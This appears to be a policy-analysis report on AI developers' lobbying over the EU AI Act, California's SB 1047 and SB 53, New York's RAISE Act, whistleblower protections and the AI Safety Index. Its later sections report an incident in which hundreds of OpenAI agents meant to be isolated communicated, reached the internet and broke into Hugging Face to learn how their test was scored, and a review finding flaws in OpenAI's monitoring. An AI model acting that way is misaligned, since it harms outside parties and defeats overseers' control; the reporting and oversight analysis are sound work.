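| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Did not treat them as inherently high-risk; gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties |
| Drop a clause making systems high-risk if people could mistake their text for a human's | Left the clause out |
| Exclude minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job advertisements | Exempted systems that do not materially affect decisions |

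Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. So had the US government, which called duties on all general-purpose providers very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Because they all asked for the same thing, nobody can tell how much OpenAI's paper influenced the outcome.

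Some of OpenAI's objections were good. One draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps to prevent misuse. It also wanted to release safety fixes without waiting for a new official assessment, and accepted that a provider should withdraw a fix that caused harm.

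Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI was offering to make some precautions a legal condition of the exemption. But OpenAI wrote that it already took many such precautions, so its proposal would have required little new work from the company.

The charge of hypocrisy also depends on dates. OpenAI sent its paper two months before it launched ChatGPT. In May 2023, eight months after the paper, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems. OpenAI could have changed its mind in between. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity surprised European legislators too during that time. Better evidence of inconsistency is that, in the same month as his testimony,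 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

The law the EU adopted in 2024 set requirements for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable, as Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) explain in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. So although OpenAI did better in the Parliament's 2023 text than its critics wanted, it did not escape regulation.

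### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, and earlier versions would have allowed the state to sue them for large penalties before any harm occurred. Amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required outside audits from 2028.

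OpenAI and Anthropic both stated their positions on the bill on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security and competition with China. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". OpenAI did object to state agencies handling risks such as chemical weapons, but it proposed no amendments.

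OpenAI also listed three bills in Congress that it supported. It said they would strengthen the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and train more people in AI. As described, none of them would have required developers to do anything about safety. OpenAI was therefore asking California to wait for federal rules without naming any that would replace the ones it opposed.

Anthropic (2024) wrote that federal rules might be best in theory, but that it feared Congress would not act in time. In an earlier letter, dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had asked for about a dozen changes to the bill as conditions for its support. Its August letter described how the legislature had responded.

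| Anthropic's request in July | The bill in August, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Abolish a planned new agency, the Frontier Model Division | Done, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Before any harm, allow enforcement only over missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders early |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a catastrophe | Done |
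| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Not done |
| Give companies 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not done |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not done |

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators made all the changes it requested. They made about half, and Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. A company that wanted amendments only to delay the law could easily have said it was unsatisfied. But Anthropic also stopped short of a clear endorsement, so both supporters and opponents of the bill would have found it awkward to blame the company for the result.

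The main request in Anthropic's suggested amendments to SB-1047 deserves more suspicion than its tone suggests. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of telling them how to prevent one. It argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, and that early rules might lock the industry into poor ones. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it had revealed many ambiguities. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* found the request particularly concerning.

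One concern is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst catastrophes might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution costs $300 million and makes a $100 billion catastrophe one percentage point less likely. It saves the public $1 billion on average, so the company ought to take it. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the precaution saves the company only $200 million on average, and the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade it to spend $300 million.

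Google and Meta were more hostile to the bill than Anthropic was. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an official analysis listed Google as opposing the bill unless legislators amended it, and Meta as having "concerns". In letters quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation.

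According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta also complained more specifically that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not exist and put unrealistic obligations on providers of open-source models. Outsiders can download and change such models, so the original developer has less control over them. Meta was then the largest American company releasing models this way, so it had an obvious interest in opposing those obligations.

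However, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims but also feared that it would harm open-source developers. Hugging Face makes money from open models, but EleutherAI is a small non-profit research group. So some of Meta's objection was probably reasonable, even if Meta would have made it whether or not it was.

The theory that large developers wanted SB 1047 to hurt small ones fits the evidence poorly. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator presented the bill as a ploy by market leaders, yet Transformer reported that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Anthropic also praised the bill for largely exempting smaller companies, an exemption that a company trying to burden them would not want.

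A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that no amendment could fix SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Critics more often make that complaint about voluntary pledges.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

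Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that his office presented as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the resulting law requires developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

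SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Under both, companies decide what their frameworks contain, the state mainly enforces publication and honesty, and the 15-day limit is the same. But SB 53 leaves out the extra liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. In August 2024, Anthropic warned that transparency alone could let companies adopt very weak safety practices with little to fear except public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines, but a company with a weak framework can easily comply with the law.

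Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. It may have accepted a compromise after seeing a stronger bill fail. It had also published a framework in 2023, so the law required it to change little. Endorsing a law that requires what a company already does is weak evidence of sincerity, though most of Anthropic's competitors offered less.

OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August, while the bill was before the legislature, urging California to align its rules with federal and international ones. It suggested that the state treat developers as complying if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. OpenAI's concern about duplication was fair, since testing the same model twice for two governments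 may not make anyone safer. But a safety agreement with a federal agency was voluntary, so a developer might have satisfied a state law with a promise it could later drop.

A year later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. Both statements could be true if OpenAI came to support the law after Newsom signed it. By then opposition was pointless and support required almost no sacrifice, so an observer should check when a company announced its support.

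Google and Meta were less visible in this debate, and trade associations made many of the industry's objections. Both companies belong to several such associations, so anyone who looks only for letters signed by the developers will miss that part of their lobbying. Shortly before passing SB 53, the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had also resisted in other bills.

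New York's RAISE Act shows why the version of a bill that a developer supports matters as much as the date of its support. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, cut the largest fine to $3 million and removed the ban. She signed it in December, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Lehane lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported, but that does not show OpenAI would have accepted the version the legislature first passed.

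### Campaign money and federal override

Companies and their executives can also influence laws by spending on elections. In August 2025, the political committee Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favoured national rules over state ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

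These donations are better evidence of what policies the donors support than of their motives. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI can say that his views are not its policy. But whatever the company writes in its letters, legislators who want to regulate it will notice that its president is paying to defeat one of them. Anthropic's gift is consistent with its public statements. But it was small for a company that investors valued at about $380 billion that month, and it may have earned the company goodwill among customers and staff.

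Much of this money concerned federal override, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws. Override can replace state rules with a strict national law or with nothing. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

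In 2024, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. But as Nguyen wrote in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, its March 2025 proposal for the new administration's AI plan asked for freedom from state laws. In their place, OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. This fits a desire to avoid regulation much better than an honest preference for federal rules, because a company with that preference would have asked for some.

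### OpenAI's requests for stricter rules in 2026

OpenAI's position changed in 2026. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework based on what state safety laws had in common. In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules.

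Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could build a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. His worry applies mainly if California extends its law to more companies, since the law does not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks.

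A rule like this could still give OpenAI an advantage over its large competitors. OpenAI had already paid for stronger monitoring, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make its rivals bear similar costs. Johnson Wax was in a similar position when it gave up chlorofluorocarbons before its competitors did, and the ban that followed was still a good one.

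On 9 September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Lehane wanted Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers and to avoid restricting open models far from the frontier, which is the reverse of what a company trying to shut out start-ups would have asked for.

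Lehane also endorsed four California bills. His descriptions show who would have to do most of the new work.

| Bill | What it would do | Who has the main new duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Set rules on registration and independence for AI auditors | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, potentially including OpenAI |
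| AB 1864 | Require screening of orders for synthetic genes | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers |

Of the four bills, only SB 1119 puts its main duties on companies like OpenAI, and it concerns children's safety, not catastrophes. All four had passed the legislature before Lehane announced his support. An endorsement at that stage can still matter, since a governor may veto a bill, but it comes too late to help win votes in the legislature. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

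Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had supported Illinois's SB 315 and proposals for independent audits in Massachusetts. Support for audits would be a real change if OpenAI gave it while legislators were still deciding. His list doesn't include the dates or letters that would show whether it did.

The best evidence of a change is OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. OpenAI backed a specific bill that would bind it, and did so before Congress had voted.

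Even so, supporting a bill costs a developer little if the bill is unlikely to pass. Suppose that complying would cost OpenAI $500 million, and that its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 10% to 12% (again, invented figures). The endorsement then costs OpenAI $10 million on average, which it might accept in exchange for a better reputation. If the endorsement would decide whether the bill passed, it could cost the full $500 million. Trump had said in September that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, so observers had reason to think a federal law was unlikely.

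Lehane also did not say whether a federal law should stop states from going further. He encouraged states to act "until Congress acts", and wrote that harmonising their rules should not mean freezing them. A federal law that sets a minimum would leave California free to require more, while one that sets a maximum could override stronger state laws. A developer facing several stronger state laws might prefer a federal maximum to no federal law at all.

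European law offers another check. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that OpenAI's list was close to rules the EU had just agreed to cut back. If OpenAI wants these duties on their merits, it should not object to similar ones in Europe, and its letters to European officials would show whether it objects.

### The proposed industry standards body

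In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to set standards for testing advanced models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release.

FINRA has powers that a voluntary club would lack. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. It can fine its members or expel them, which usually ends their business, and a government agency oversees it. An AI body would need an act of Congress to have the same powers. Without that act, a developer that failed a test could ignore the result or leave the body. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had this weakness, while a regulator backed the nuclear industry's association.

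Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as shared measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems. Lehane wrote that industry standards should add to federal law, not replace it. The developers could show that they mean this by asking Congress to give the body legal powers when they create it. If they instead start a voluntary body and cite it as a reason to delay legislation, that will be a clear case of pre-emptive self-regulation. It will also be industry-wide, the kind that most reduced support for strict rules in the experiments.

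### What the positions have in common

The table compares the best-documented positions. The last column is a judgement, and in several rows another explanation fits nearly as well.

| Developer | Bill | What it did | Result | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022 | Asked for narrower duties | Parliament's 2023 text met most of its main requests | Avoiding regulation, with some sound objections |
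| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Veto | Avoiding regulation |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Asked the state to accept other agreements as compliance; later supported the law | Law without outside audits | Avoiding regulation in 2025 |
| OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | Supported it | Still a proposal in September 2026 | Honest support, or a cheap endorsement |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | About half the changes; veto | Honest disagreement about design |
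| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed it before the governor signed | Law close to its own proposal, without the liability | Honest support, or shaping the law to fit its existing practice |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | RAISE Act | Welcomed the final version | Law with smaller fines and no ban on risky releases | Acceptance of a cheap law |
| Google | EU AI Act | Lobbied to put the burden on companies that use AI | Similar to OpenAI's | Avoiding regulation |
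| Google | SB 1047 | Opposed it unless amended | Veto | Avoiding regulation, unless its amendments kept the main duties |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Objected to missing standards and burdens on open models | Veto | Avoiding regulation, with a reasonable point about open models |

This record offers little support for start-ups' complaints that large developers want regulation to keep out smaller competitors. The large developers mostly tried to weaken or stop the bills, and when OpenAI and Anthropic supported rules, they wanted to exempt small companies. Large developers may still want rules that burden one another, but that would be harder to detect from their letters.

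A desire to avoid regulation explains most of OpenAI's conduct up to 2025. The company supported regulation in general, but objected to each strong proposal that might soon bind it and said another level of government should act instead. OpenAI's critics also have to explain why its conduct changed in 2026. The incidents that summer gave the company both a sincere reason to change and a strong need to look responsible, and one episode is not enough evidence to tell which motive led to the change.

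A bill that is close to passing would better distinguish the two motives. Observers could check whether OpenAI asks for changes to the FRONTIER Act's next drafts that keep the evaluators but limit what they may see or publish. They could also watch how OpenAI reacts to an amendment letting states set stricter rules. A company that wants strong national rules for safety's sake can accept that amendment more easily than one that mainly wants to avoid California's rules. For Anthropic, the equivalent test is a bill that goes well beyond its existing practice, such as one that makes developers liable for catastrophes and requires them to carry enough insurance to cover the damages.

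## Evidence from staff and outside assessors

Employees can tell outsiders whether a developer talks about danger in private as it does in public, and which requests for safety work its managers refused. The developer's letters to legislators about a bill show what it asked for, but not what its executives said to one another about it. Employees can disclose such conversations much sooner than internal records are likely to come out. The cigarette companies' records took about forty years to reach the public.

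Employees' grievances, friendships and careers can also influence what they say, so a listener should ask what the person saw, what they gave up by speaking, and whether others who were there confirm it. A sacrifice suggests that the speaker believes the claim, but people sometimes give up a great deal for a mistaken belief. To judge whether the claim is true, the listener needs the answers to the other two questions.

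### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In early 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity (shares or similar rights) they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking equity worth nearly $2 million according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

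That May, after press reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity because he could have lost the money.

While the agreements were in force, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of former staff, because people who had signed would keep quiet whether they were contented or frightened. The agreements are also evidence about OpenAI. Many employers offer departing staff extra money for a similar promise, often just to avoid embarrassment. But OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned, and a company confident in its record would have had less reason to do that.

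In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that keep staff silent about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is consistent with the complaint, but it makes it harder for readers to judge what those six had seen.

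### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer broke the law. Sayidali and her co-authors point out that these laws didn't help the people who signed the letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In 2024, an engineer who thought her company was about to release a dangerous model often had no violation to report.

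California's SB 53 has partly filled this gap since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for telling managers or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. But it does not protect posts on social media, and it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher who trains models might have no protection.

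Congress has considered a broader law since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but their summary did not name the bills.

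Even with a good law, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a case serves as a warning to everyone still at the company, because almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

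### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic for a total of three years. In a series of posts viewed more than 100 million times, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

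Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, so it was against his financial interest to criticize that company more harshly, as he did when he said many there had not absorbed what was at stake. However, a resignation that makes someone famous can lead to other work, so he may have lost less than the shares were worth.

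Coxon made several claims, and they are not equally well supported. The table compares two of them with Kokotajlo's.

| Claim | What the speaker saw | What the speaker risked or gave up | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI demanded silence from departing staff (Kokotajlo) | The agreement that OpenAI wanted him to sign | Nearly $2 million | OpenAI, which withdrew the agreements |
| People building AI privately fear that it could kill everyone (Coxon) | Conversations with colleagues at two companies | Anthropic shares due to vest in two months | Two senior researchers at Anthropic |
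| Competition will force companies to cut corners on safety (Coxon) | Pressure to move fast | The same shares | Nobody yet, because it is a prediction |

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he worried about what it would do later, and thought its staff sometimes exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China in ways that helped justify pressing on. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had joined because of them, and left because he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. His complaint was therefore largely that Anthropic's efforts were not enough.

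Anthropic did not immediately comment on Jacob Coxon's departure. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the company had recently described steps to put safety ahead of speed where they conflict. Two of its staff gave more informative replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger defended the company's effort but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight work, also supported Coxon's account, writing in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*.

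Hubinger's admission is more credible than a reassurance would be, because it gives customers and legislators a reason to distrust his employer. A cigarette company's research chief probably would not have written something similar under his own name in 1954. But Hubinger and Marks may agree with Coxon partly because people who fear AI are drawn to jobs in alignment. Their replies are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is right.

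Coxon's testimony is evidence against the view that warnings of extinction are only marketing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If so, the public hears a milder version of what developers believe. That gives some support to the view that safety claims are meant to reassure the public, even at companies that openly warn of catastrophe.

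### The people who do not write letters

Contented employees rarely write public letters, so a reader who knows Anthropic's staff mainly through one resignation knows little about what a typical employee thinks. Counting resignations doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 people. At the first, 50 are seriously alarmed about safety, and at the second, 300 are. If one in 50 alarmed employees writes a public letter, there will be one letter from the first company and six from the second. But if the second company threatens to take equity from staff who speak out, perhaps only one in 300 of its alarmed employees will write one. There will then be one letter from each company, although the second has six times as many alarmed employees.

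Staff accounts also tend to favour the developers. People who think a company reckless may never apply to work there, and those who stay often hold shares whose value depends on public confidence. Outsiders would learn more from an anonymous survey of the whole workforce, run by someone the staff trusted, than from any number of letters. Until one exists, claims that current employees confirm, as Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's, deserve more weight than claims made only by people who have left.

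### The AI Safety Index

Outside assessors can compare companies using the same questions, which is hard for an employee who has worked at only one or two of them. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

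The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI) answered it. The Institute then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the domains they knew about. They applied absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

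The scale gives 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds about 0.3 and a minus subtracts about 0.3. Anthropic's six published grades were B+, B, two B−s, C+ and D+, which average (3.3 + 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 1.3) / 6 = 2.55. The Institute reported 2.66, presumably because it averaged the domain scores before rounding them to letters.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
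|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

(The Institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C overall, but one passage of its text says C+.)

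Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers considered whether the company had published a credible strategy, how it monitored and controlled models used internally, what safety research it published, and how much it helped outside researchers. They found that even the three highest-scoring companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and that these companies led mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan sensible but entirely inadequate. Hubinger, writing from inside the company three months later, said much the same.

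Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score. Companies also earn points for measures like watermarking images and protecting users' privacy, so the last column of the table is more useful to a reader worried mainly about catastrophe.

The Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, chose the indicators and gathered the evidence. It says that it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest, but several have taken public positions. For example, David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction, and Sneha Revanur founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. In October 2025, the Institute organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed that call, though a careful company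 could reasonably reject it.

A panel that was too harsh on everyone would lower all the grades but leave the order much the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades themselves. The Institute published its evidence, so readers can check it, but kept each reviewer's grades confidential. More seriously, the Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The Index can expose a company that says too little or contradicts itself, but a company that lied consistently might still get a good grade.

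The reviewers could compare what companies said about whistleblowing with what they did. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta had described reasonable policies, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also found that OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Alibaba's records did not match their policies.

### How OpenAI can score 83% and get a C

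OpenAI came first in the study of the 2023 White House commitments, with 83%, but got a C in the 2026 assessment. Two years of decline might explain the lower grade, but the results would have differed anyway because the two assessments measure different things.

The earlier study measured only evidence of kept promises, so keeping a modest promise counted as much as keeping an ambitious one, and OpenAI was not marked down for failing to do things it had never promised. The Index grades a company's practices by the reviewers' standards. OpenAI's grades were therefore affected by two things it had not promised the White House: a credible plan for controlling superintelligence and support for state safety laws.

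The White House study gave OpenAI credit for letting a government body test its models. The Index's reviewers also praised OpenAI's outside testing, but they objected that OpenAI paid some of the testers and that the testing finished only after many of its own staff had started using the model. A company can keep its promise to allow outside tests without fixing either problem.

The 83% is better evidence than the C of whether OpenAI did what it said, but the C is better evidence of whether that was enough. Neither reflects the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after both assessments had stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack in the same month that the Index named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. An unreleased model did most of the agents' work during the attack, and assessors who rely on published documents can hardly judge such models.

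### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After the incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its internal records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July 2026, then asked them back twice in August to resolve questions they had raised. They spent a total of six days in its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

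OpenAI gave the three researchers about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They could not read all of this in six days, so they relied heavily on AI systems, which they said were often unreliable. Wijk said these systems accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily. The extra visits mattered because the researchers' view of the incident changed considerably over the six days, and they learned some of the most important facts only on the last day. Cotra described this in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

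The researchers found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder, they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, not to steal its answers, which revised OpenAI's earlier explanation of the motive. The public therefore has an account of the attack from people outside OpenAI who saw the underlying records.

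The investigation gives no comparable account of how OpenAI itself behaved. OpenAI set the dates it could cover, and the researchers concentrated on one week in July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. The Indian Express reported that Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part.

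The most damaging statement about OpenAI's conduct came from OpenAI itself. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that the company admitted a team had noticed models under test reaching the open internet in late May, and that it could have responded sooner to early signs. The admission is believable because it hurts OpenAI. But the company may still have left out a worse failure, and the outside researchers had no mandate to look for one.

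METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring took place in the same weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes terms under which the researchers had wide access to the company's systems but the public learned less.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Pilot review of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Three | Two |
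| Period | Six days on site, July and August | 21 July to 11 August |
| What they could examine | Transcripts and messages, mostly from one week | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| What the public received | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Removal of sensitive passages | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether important material was missing | OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed |

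OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of these limits, since a visitor could carry trade secrets to a rival. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation of an AI incident would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could learn from interviews, but not from the agents' transcripts, who knew about the warning signs in May and what they did.

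### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss an auditor

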